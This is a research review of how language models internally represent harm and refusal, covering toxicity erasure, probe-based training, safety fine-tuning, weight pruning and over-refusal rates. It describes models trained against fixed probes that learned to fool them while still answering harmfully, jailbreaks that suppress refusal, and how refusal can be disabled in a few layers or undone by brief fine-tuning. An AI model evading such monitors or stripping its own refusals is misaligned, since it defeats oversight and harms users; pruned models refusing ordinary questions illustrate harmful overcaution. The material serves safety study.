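If someone pastes in a cruel message from a colleague and asks how to reply, a helpful model has to recognize that the message is cruel. REPO has the model read toxic text like this and rewards it for processing the text as if it were harmless. If the erasure were complete, the model might miss the insult and answer pleasantly, producing less abuse without having any standard against it.

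*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) draws a similar distinction between unlearning, which removes a concept in every context, and safety training, which teaches a model when to use it. A norm against abuse also depends on context, which unlearning ignores. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that removing knowledge can't reliably give a model better values, because values depend on its broader knowledge and abilities.

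It is unknown whether REPO makes models worse at identifying toxic text. Sepahvand and colleagues did not test the trained models on this task, and a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that the ability survives. Any loss could be small, because a model processing later tokens never reads the last layer's output at earlier ones. It could therefore pass REPO's discriminator and still use information from its middle layers to answer "yes" when asked whether a comment is abusive.

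Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, fitted new probes after detoxifying a small Gemma model, although their training did not try to erase the internal difference between toxic and benign text. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic answer above a random benign one. New probes reached 0.77 after ordinary DPO, in which a text classifier chose the preferred answers. They reached 0.93 when a probe on the model's activations chose the answers instead, and 0.99 when ten probes did. So even training that targets only outputs may reduce the internal difference. But each result comes from a single run, and only 11% of answers were toxic after ordinary DPO, which probably left the new probes with few examples to learn from.

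The nearest test on larger models is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which covers harmful answers in general. The researchers fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters until probes classified the activations on their answers as benign. When the probes were fixed, the models learned to produce activations that passed as benign but still gave harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probes, harmful answers became much rarer, and new linear probes could still detect harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the original 0.88 and 0.89. This is encouraging, but the training acted on the models' own answers, whereas REPO acts on toxic text supplied to the model and so could do more damage to its ability to recognize such text.

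The models in that study openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one explained that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were broken text. The new probes show that the models still represented harm, but the fajita answer gives no sign that the request was unacceptable.

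## Recognising harm and refusing as separate internal signals

When a chat model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. The output looks the same in both cases, as *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) points out, but the two failures need different remedies. Refusals are ambiguous too, because a model can decline a request without having judged it harmful.

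### Subtracting one average from another

To look for these signals, researchers usually run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through a model and subtract one average activation from the other:

$$r_\ell=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p\in H}h_\ell(p)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}h_\ell(p)$$

Here $H$ and $S$ are the harmful and harmless prompts, and $h_\ell(p)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, read at a chosen token. Whatever the two sets share, such as grammar or typical length, roughly cancels out, leaving a direction $r_\ell$ that researchers can use for steering. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in many chat models depends on a low-dimensional signal in the residual stream.

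But a well-behaved model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so researchers can't tell from the subtraction whether the direction represents harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture. To find out, they need harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

### Where each signal appears

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mistakes to separate the two signals in three Llama and Qwen chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed marker that ends the user's turn. They had noticed that refusals depend heavily on this marker, although it contains no information about the request.

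At each point, the team located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to.

| Mistake | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
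| Harmless request, refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations group by harmfulness at the first point and by the model's response at the second. The grouping by response is unsurprising, because the model predicts the first word of its reply from the last token of the prompt, and "Sorry" needs a different activation from "Sure". The grouping by harmfulness is more informative, because it means the model answered some requests even though it represented them much like the harmful ones it refuses.

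Harmful requests might also cluster together because they share words like "bomb". *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this in Falcon-Mamba, a language model without attention, using a version of XSTest, a test built around harmless prompts that sound harmful. A probe limited to surface features scored an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, but the harm probe still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the same study, probes also detected harm in five Mamba base models, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.99. In those models, at least, the ability to recognise harm came from pretraining, like GPT-2's ability to recognise toxicity.

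### What steering each signal does

The two directions are nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Yet steering along either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe. To tell their effects apart, Zhao and colleagues devised a "reply inversion" task. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Judging a request harmful should therefore lead the model to answer with an agreeable word instead of a refusing one.

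| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (when added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (when subtracted) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction passes this test convincingly. If it only promoted the language of refusal, adding it could not have changed "No" to "Certainly".

The evidence that the refusal direction does not change the judgement is weaker. The cake answer stays at "No", but steering could have changed the judgement and hidden the change by making the word "No" more likely. The bomb example shows that the push towards "No" is strong enough to reverse a correct answer. Swapping the answer words, so that "No" meant harmful, would help to settle this.

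A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction has a fairly shallow effect, because it directly elicits refusing words. They left open whether models also represent the idea of declining a request.

Later work found a similar separation in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 23% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. *HARC* (2026) finds separate directions in five model families, but their similarity depends on the layer, so a single cosine is a poor summary of a whole model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions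 are close together halfway through the model and furthest apart in the late layers.

### When the judgement survives but the refusal fails

Some jailbreaks work by lowering the refusal signal while the harm signal stays high. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal was also largely unchanged in models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. They used this signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its internal representation falls into at the end of the instruction. On jailbreaks that use persuasion against Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta built for this purpose.

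The harm directions also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could explain why training a model to accept one kind of harmful request can weaken its refusals of other kinds, since the training would act on a shared refusal signal.

For refusals to reflect a learned norm, the model's judgement of harm would have to control them. Steering along the harmfulness direction does cause refusals in the models Zhao and colleagues tested, but this may not be true of all models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* examined four models and found that refusal draws on the harm signal in two of them, with causal evidence for OLMo but only a correlation for GPT-OSS. In a third model, refusal draws on broader moral content, and the results for the fourth were unclear.

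### How fine-tuning separates unsafe inputs

Zhao and colleagues studied finished models. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built a small-scale version of safety training to see how it creates a separation. They started from the observation that a task and its object are usually harmless on their own. Asking a model to design a cycle is harmless, and so is asking about the history of bombs, but asking it to design a bomb is harmful.

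Each input to their small transformer therefore combined task tokens, which stood for operations on symbols, with a string of symbols from an artificial grammar. The combination determined whether an input counted as unsafe. The model first learned to carry out every operation. The team then trained it to keep doing so on safe inputs but to respond to unsafe ones with a fixed "null" token, a stand-in for "I can't help with that". They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and an unlearning method.

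After each kind of training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. The team measured this with

$$\tau(x)=\lVert a(x)-\mu_U\rVert-\lVert a(x)-\mu_S\rVert$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation on an input and $\mu_U$ and $\mu_S$ are the unsafe and safe averages. The value is positive if the input lies closer to the safe average. DPO and unlearning pushed the clusters further apart than supervised fine-tuning did.

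The cause was a small change $\Delta W$ to the MLP weights. Safe inputs had almost no component along the directions that $\Delta W$ responds to, so $\Delta W x$ was close to zero for them. Unsafe inputs had a much larger component, and $\Delta W$ added outputs that lay mostly outside the range the old weights could produce. In effect, training added a response to unsafe inputs and left the rest of the processing nearly unchanged. After training, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among unsafe activations, compared with 12% among safe ones. This may help explain why researchers can find a refusal direction by simple subtraction.

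To test whether $\Delta W$ really drives the behaviour, the team scaled it up:

$$W_\alpha=W_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\Delta W$$

With $\alpha$ above 1, the supervised model resisted jailbreaks better and still performed well on safe inputs.

Successful jailbreaks produced activations very similar to those of safe inputs, and $\Delta W$ hardly responded to them. This seems to conflict with the finding that a harm signal survives jailbreaks, but the two results come from different token positions. Jain and colleagues measured activations from the last input token onwards, where the reply takes shape. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmful requests look harmless at that stage if the model is going to answer them. The miniature models also had no concept of harm before safety training, which defined "unsafe" only as an input that should get the null token, so they had no earlier harm signal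 that could survive a jailbreak.

The clustering also appeared in a comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on 500 safe and unsafe instructions. The chat versions had other post-training besides safety training, so safety training may not account for the whole effect.

### Does the training method matter?

Much of this work grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment teaches it which style of response to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) cites evidence for the hypothesis, such as the success of fine-tuning on a few examples or changing only a few parameters. It also notes that critics could challenge the hypothesis because nobody had defined "knowledge"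 or "capabilities" precisely. In its own version, a short program that can use a pretrained model is enough to perform many complex tasks.

In 2024, Qi and colleagues reported that safety alignment mostly altered the first few tokens of a model's output. A refusal direction that triggers words like "Sorry" fits this finding well. But the finding is about models from 2024 and may not apply to every training method.

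*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on the same three base models. The first, supervised fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate safe answers. The second was a version of this that added written reasoning about whether the request was harmful. The third, ORPO, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as DPO does, but without a frozen reference model. The table shows how often jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak dataset succeeded and how often the models refused harmless prompts from XSTest.

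| Model | Measure | Base | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Successful jailbreaks | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| | Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Successful jailbreaks | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| | Harmless prompts refused | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Successful jailbreaks | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
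| | Harmless prompts refused | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

ORPO's advantage against jailbreaks may come partly from its data. The other two methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts built from the safety dataset alone. The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate because both supervised versions used the same prompts. Reasoning greatly reduced unnecessary refusals in Gemma and Qwen but had little effect on resistance to these jailbreaks.

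The methods also had different internal effects. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain supervised training and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from supervised training with reasoning, even though the two supervised methods used the same prompts. In Llama after plain supervised training, a late attention head that worked against refusal had the largest effect. After training with reasoning, an MLP in the last layer did. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effect under every method. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) proposes more generally that attention recognises harm and MLPs produce the refusal.

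The timing of the model's decision may explain some of the difference. The Gemma and Qwen models trained with reasoning wrote out their reasoning before every answer, including refusals, so less of the decision may be detectable before the reasoning starts. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama version often skipped the written reasoning on plainly harmful requests and its direction still differed.

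Nguyen and colleagues also steered the models towards refusal at two sets of layers. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering the layers where harmful and harmless prompts differed most cut successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points. Steering the layers with the strongest causal effect on refusal cut them by only 5.8 points. The researchers call the first set "recognition" layers, but they identified these layers by taking the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, which can't separate recognition from refusal.

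Small differences in these results may not be meaningful. When the team ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions, it switched from refusing to complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

### Safety hidden by later training

Post-training can also weaken refusals. Two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning training hides a model's safety mechanisms without removing them.

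They first tried prompts that encourage safe answers. The most effective one halved the 8-billion-parameter model's rate, from 33% to 17%, but its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 88% to 77%. This suggested that reasoning and safety compete. To test the idea, the team scored each weight by its size and the strength of the input it receives:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Removing weights that scored highly on reasoning problems but not on a safety dataset made harmful answers much rarer, whereas removing a random 20% made no difference.

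The random control was not a fair match, because the targeted pruning spared weights that matter for safe answers and the random pruning did not. A better control would remove random weights while sparing the same safety-related ones. The safety dataset came from AdvBench, one of the two benchmarks in the test, and the team chose the pruning settings by their results on the other benchmark. A pruned model may also give fewer harmful answers just because it has become worse at answering.

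The team's repair method, SafeReAct, gives stronger evidence. It trains a small set of added weights so that the model's activations on harmful prompts match those of its pruned copy, which also receives a reminder to avoid harm. On ordinary tasks, the training aims to keep the activations close to those of the original model. The training uses no examples of refusals.

| Model | Harmful answers before | After | Task accuracy before | After |
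|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33% | 0% | 88% | 87% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45% | 1% | 92% | 91% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% | 0% | 93% | 91% |
| UltraMedical 8B | 66% | 6% | 77% | 74% |

The accuracy figures are for school maths for the first three models and medical exam questions for UltraMedical. A financial model's harmful answers fell from 47% to 3%, so the effect isn't specific to reasoning.

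It is less clear what SafeReAct restored. Li and colleagues note that the R1-distilled models did not start from safety-tuned models, so they may have had no refusal training to mask. The models could have learned to recognise harm during pretraining, and SafeReAct may have connected that recognition to refusal for the first time. OpenThinker is a better example of masking because its developers started from a safety-tuned Qwen model. Applying SafeReAct to a model with no safety training would show how much the method adds by itself. Measuring the harm and refusal signals separately would show whether reasoning training had weakened one or both.

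### Why there may be no separate safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models for a part that contains the safety mechanisms and did not find one (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, ICLR 2026). Developers might hope to find and protect such a part if safety mechanisms can survive further training.

They took the change in weights between a base model and its aligned version and extracted its strongest directions, $U_k$. They then fine-tuned the aligned model further, on either maths or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change $\Delta$ that lay along those directions:

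$$\Delta_{\text{kept}}=U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta$$

The alignment directions do not appear to be specific to safety, because they mattered for maths training as well as harmful training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, keeping the strongest quarter of the directions gave a maths accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for a random quarter. Harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.80 compared with about 1.65. After training on a mixture with 20% harmful data, removing the alignment directions from the weight change lowered harmfulness and maths accuracy together.

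The results for activations were similar. In some models, the dominant directions for two sets of harmful prompts overlapped less with each other than with those for maths problems.

Ponkshe and colleagues consider this compatible with steering. A steering experiment shows that one direction strongly affects refusal in one version of a model, but that direction may also affect other abilities and may not work after further training. Nguyen and colleagues found that steering the supervised Llama model towards refusal cut its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero, and that each training method produced a different refusal direction. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed, so the overlap between refusal and other abilities varies between models.

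The overlap measure can also miss a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, because it compares only the directions along which activations are largest. Suppose both kinds of prompt vary along the same 100 directions with a standard deviation of 10, while one further direction has a value near +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. That direction contributes about 0.01% of the total squared size, so the overlap would be almost complete, yet a linear probe could separate the two sets perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues' measurements therefore aren't enough to support their conclusion that safety is "not linearly separable". A linear probe in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* separated harmful from harmless prompts in Llama-3.1-8B with an AUC of 1.00.

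Their weight results are also compatible with Jain and colleagues' finding that $\Delta W$ acts mainly on unsafe inputs. That finding concerns which inputs a weight change acts on, while multiplying by $U_kU_k^{\top}$ selects the directions of the change's output. Training could make a model respond specifically to harmful requests even if that response lies in directions the model uses for everything else. A monitor could then read the harm signal reliably, but filtering later weight changes to protect refusals would also remove some of what the model had usefully learned.

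## Removing the weights that produce harmful answers

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a separate part of a model that keeps it safe and did not find one. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the weights a model needs to answer a harmful request. In aligned models (those with safety fine-tuning), they found a tiny set of these weights that they could remove with little damage to other abilities. They could not do this in several base models, which makes their study the strongest evidence yet that alignment training reorganises a model internally.

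### Scoring each weight

The team prevented each model from refusing, gave it 412 harmful requests from AdvBench and kept its answers. They then scored every weight $W$ by how much it helps to produce those answers:

$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W},\qquad L=-\log p(\text{harmful answer}\mid\text{request})$$

The loss $L$ is high when the model is unlikely to write the harmful answer. The gradient $\partial L/\partial W$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight $W$ increases. Setting the weight to zero should therefore change the loss by about $-I(W)$, where $I(W) = W\,\partial L/\partial W$.

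Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2. Its score is −0.1, so removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10% less likely. If the gradient were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and removing the weight would make the harmful answer about 10% more likely. Only weights with negative scores are candidates for removal. Removing the weights with the most positive scores from Llama-3.1-8B instead reduced the share of harmful requests it refused from 85% to 6%.

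Many weights that help a model write harmful answers also help it write ordinary ones, because both need grammar and facts. The team therefore scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign of each score, since a weight with a strong effect in either direction may matter. They removed only the weights that ranked near the top for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones.

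For Llama, the team started with the 0.004% of weights most important for harmful answers and excluded any that were also in the top 0.07% for ordinary text. They report removing between about 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's parameters, so at least three quarters of Llama's candidates must have been important for ordinary tasks too. For the two larger Qwen models, the same figures imply that at most about half were. The removed weights are separable from those important for ordinary tasks partly because the method excludes any that overlap.

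### What the pruned models could still do

In an 8-billion-parameter model, 0.001% is about 80,000 weights. The team tested the aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B in settings that limited refusal. The models could still refuse in some settings, but not in the strictest. The classifier StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willingly and specifically it met the harmful request.

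The table gives scores with refusal fully prevented. The AdvBench results are for pruning that lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, by at most five percentage points. HEx-PHI is a separate set of requests, from which the team used those involving adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation.

| Model | AdvBench, before pruning | AdvBench, after | HEx-PHI, after |
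|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The AdvBench scores probably overstate how well the method works, because the team used the same 100 requests to choose how many weights to remove. On HEx-PHI, unpruned Llama scored 0.67, so pruning roughly halved its score. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept much of its ability to give harmful answers. In other settings that weakened refusal differently, pruning cut the scores by between 32% and more than 99%, depending on the model and setting.

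General abilities declined much less. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and average scores on a group of reasoning tests fell by four or five points. Instruction following declined most. The pruned models usually refused harmful requests when they could. Otherwise they often wrote broken text, such as a long run of the letter "I" in reply to a request about poisoning someone, though they still answered trivia questions coherently.

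Pruned models also refuse harmless requests. After pruning, Llama declined 70% of a set of ordinary questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model apologised in 73% of its replies, though it went on to answer most of the questions. Some of the removed weights had apparently suppressed refusal, so part of the fall in harmful answers comes from extra refusals. The scores with refusal fully prevented are therefore the best measure of what else pruning removed.

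### Controls and transfer

To check whether removing any 80,000 weights would damage a model in this way, the team removed random weights, matching the number taken from each weight matrix and the sizes of those weights. Neither harmful answers nor general abilities changed. The team also kept the top-ranked weights and removed the next group in the ranking. This lowered harmfulness scores less than removing the top-ranked weights did, especially in the Qwen models and when refusal was fully prevented. In Llama, it also damaged instruction following more.

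In another control, Orgad and colleagues used the same method to remove factual knowledge, scoring weights on answers to TriviaQA questions. As factual accuracy fell, harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. They conclude that the method can cleanly isolate some abilities but not others. But harmful instructions depend on facts, so removing factual knowledge should make them less accurate. A better comparison would be with another narrow kind of answer, such as recipes or legal letters. If the method could remove recipes as cleanly as it removes harmful answers, being separable would not be specific to harm.

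The team then tested whether different kinds of harm depend on the same weights. They scored weights on requests from one category, leaving out any requests that also belonged to a second category, then pruned the model and tested it on the second category. To test transfer from malware to privacy violation, for example, they excluded requests for malware that steals personal data. In almost every pairing, pruning for one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the other. Pruning the weights chosen for malware sharply reduced hate speech, the category closest to toxicity.

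The weights selected for different harms overlapped considerably with one another but hardly at all with those selected for trivia. An earlier version of the study was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. The current title replaces "unified" with "shared across harm types", which fits the partial overlap better.

### Separability as a trade-off

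The team pruned each model to many different degrees and plotted harmfulness against TriviaQA accuracy to see how separable the two are. A single pruned model can't show this, because its result depends on how many weights were removed. Harmfulness drops steeply before accuracy starts to fall if the two depend on different weights, but both decline together if they depend on the same ones.

The next table compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions when refusal is only partly prevented. It shows the largest reduction in harmfulness achieved without lowering TriviaQA accuracy by more than five points.

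| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 66% |

The contrast is clear in Llama but almost absent in Qwen. Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining already included some alignment data, because its base models often refused or gave warnings, and did so far more often after pruning. Across all the models, larger reductions in harmfulness tended to go with larger increases in refusal (correlation 0.66).

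Pruning seems to work on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, which had no explicit safety training, but most of the gain came from refusals and warnings, which rose from 40% to 83% of replies. With refusal fully prevented, pruning reduced harmful answers by only 12% for the same loss of general ability, compared with 82% for Llama and over 90% for both Qwen models. By this test, the weights that produce harmful answers in Mistral can't be usefully separated from the rest, and learning to follow instructions is not enough to make them separable.

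*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) is less strict about which models count as aligned, and includes Mistral among them. It describes a different, gradient-free pruning method as removing unsafe parameters while preserving useful abilities. Whether a model that can no longer refuse would pass the same test is a separate question.

The team did not test base models with refusal fully prevented, so the direct comparison between base and aligned models partly measures differences in refusal. The team also had to use the base models' aligned versions to write the openings of the harmful answers used for scoring. Model size also matters, and alignment training alone doesn't guarantee that harmful answers can be separated from general ability. Among Qwen's instruction-tuned models, the team could not separate the two at 1.5 billion parameters, and could do so at 7 billion only with a considerable trade-off.

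### Where it appears in OLMo 3

Checkpoints from a single model allow a closer comparison. The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from every stage of training its OLMo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), and Orgad and colleagues pruned six of the 7-billion-parameter ones. The table again shows how much pruning reduced harmfulness while lowering TriviaQA accuracy by at most five points.

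| Checkpoint | Refusal partly prevented | Refusal fully prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37% | Not tested |
| Midtraining | 46% | Not tested |
| Long-context training | 70% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| DPO | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning works well only if the model can still refuse. It raised refusals and warnings from 46% to 96% of replies, so it was mostly strengthening refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, pruning also impairs harmful answers when the model can't refuse. If accuracy is allowed to fall by up to ten points, the reductions are 39% after supervised fine-tuning, 94% after DPO and 96% after reinforcement learning. With the same limit, the reduction for Mistral is 40%, about the same as for OLMo after supervised fine-tuning, even though OLMo had been trained on safety data by then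 and Mistral had not.

#### What changed between the checkpoints

The jump at the DPO stage does not show that either DPO or safety data caused it. The supervised stage had already included about 110,000 safety prompts (5% of its total), while the DPO stage used about 27,000 (10% of a much smaller set). According to Ettinger and colleagues, many of the preferred answers came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small Qwen model. Such pairs teach the model to prefer better answers in general, whereas Orgad and colleagues describe a narrower preference for aligned over misaligned answers.

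To produce the supervised checkpoint, the developers first trained the long-context model to reason at length and then fine-tuned it to give shorter answers. They had also mixed instruction data into midtraining, so the earlier checkpoints were not trained only on web text. Reinforcement learning covered chat, mathematics and code, which is consistent with the small difference between the last two checkpoints. Researchers could isolate the cause by running the DPO stage twice from the same checkpoint, once with the safety pairs and once with the same number of harmless pairs.

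Greater separability also did not make OLMo respond more safely to ordinary harmful requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to two sets of prompts at the same three stages.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
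| DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came before DPO, and the DPO model was somewhat worse than the supervised one. The difference on SORRY-Bench is small, given that a second run of the supervised checkpoint gave 3.9% instead of 3.0%, but the increase on AILuminate is clearer. In the developers' own safety tests, the three aligned checkpoints scored almost the same, at 89.5, 89.9 and 87.6. The models' answers alone give no reason to think that DPO changed anything important inside them.

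The OLMo result is compatible with the finding that DPO barely changed GPT-2's weights. The pruning curves show that OLMo's weights have come to play more distinct roles, which does not require large changes in the weights themselves. A weight's score depends partly on its gradient, which depends on the rest of the network, so many small changes elsewhere could make a weight matter less for ordinary answers even if that weight stayed almost the same. OLMo's DPO stage was also much broader than GPT-2's, with about 260,000 prompts on many subjects.

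### Writing harmful answers and recognising harm

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the pruned models still understood harm by asking them to judge whether requests were harmful and explain why. The pruned models refused these tasks too. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 99% of requests for an explanation, up from 1% before pruning. The team therefore prevented the models from refusing to see what they could still do.

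| Measure | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests judged harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Pruning reduced the models' ability to write harmful answers far more than their ability to recognise and explain harm. Orgad and colleagues describe the other abilities as largely intact, but pruned Llama judged almost a third of harmless requests to be harmful, and Qwen's explanations became noticeably worse. The reduced ability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones could also contribute to the refusals of ordinary financial questions.

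Removing the weights that produce refusals had nearly the opposite effect. Both models mostly stopped refusing and readily gave harmful answers, so a model can lose the ability to refuse or the ability to produce harmful answers while keeping the other. This pruning also made the models worse at explaining why a request is harmful. After more aggressive refusal pruning, Qwen wrote that a request to distribute pirated software was harmful because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates.

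The sets of weights selected for writing harmful answers, refusing, detecting harm and explaining it hardly overlapped. Sets can depend on each other without overlapping, as the damage to explanations shows. In Llama, the team could not remove harm detection without also damaging factual knowledge and coherence, so detection there seems to rely on weights that the model also uses for many other things. These results fit the separate activation signals for harm and refusal. They also show that producing harmful text depends on another set of weights.

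### Why refusal stays fragile

Even if alignment training reorganises the weights behind harmful answers, people can still get such answers by preventing refusal. The OLMo scores before pruning help explain why. With refusal fully prevented, the model scored 0.60 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.64 after DPO and 0.62 after reinforcement learning. DPO made the relevant weights easier to remove, but it didn't remove them or make them less effective. Unless someone prunes them, the model still depends on refusal to keep harmful answers from the user.

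Refusal is also easier to disable because it depends on a small part of the network. The team searched for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which removing the refusal weights had the same effect as removing them everywhere. Five to seven layers, or 11% to 16% of the total, were enough in each model. In Llama, which has 32 layers, these were layers 11 to 15, counting from zero.

Removing weights from a comparably short run of layers did not stop harmful answers. In Llama, the weights had to be removed from half the layers, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough. These weights, though few, are therefore spread widely through the network. An intervention in a narrow band of layers can stop a model from refusing while leaving most of what it needs to answer intact.

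Pruning is not a permanent solution either. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, so most of the underlying knowledge must have survived. Recovery was incomplete because some answers had the form of harmful instructions but no usable content. The StrongREJECT classifier can miss this difference. When asked for a poem praising the Holocaust, the unpruned model praised it and the pruned model condemned it, but StrongREJECT rated the condemnation as more harmful (0.47 against 0.36).

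The experiments show that the selected weights are necessary for much of a model's harmful output, but not that they are sufficient to produce it. If the team kept only those weights and set all others to zero, the model would stop working, because even a harmful answer needs grammar, facts and the ability to follow a request. Fine-tuning can adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

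The pruning results are compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' failure to find a separate safety subspace, possibly because the two studies tested for different things. Ponkshe and colleagues examined directions formed from many weights and tested whether these controlled only safety. Orgad and colleagues selected individual weights whose removal affected harmful answers more than ordinary ones. A model can contain such weights even if safety training and training for other tasks mostly change it along the same directions. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) still treats safety as highly entangled with general learning.

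Finding important weights also isn't enough to protect a model during later training. Ponkshe and colleagues cite work that found small groups of weights whose removal weakened alignment. Freezing those weights during further fine-tuning did not preserve alignment, because training could still change the model's behaviour through the other weights.

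## Toxic text in the pretraining data

The training methods described so far all start from a model that has already learned abusive language from the web. Developers still commonly try to prevent this by removing abusive text before pretraining, reasoning that a model can't produce language it wasn't trained on. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for harmful and not-safe-for-work content among its safety measures.

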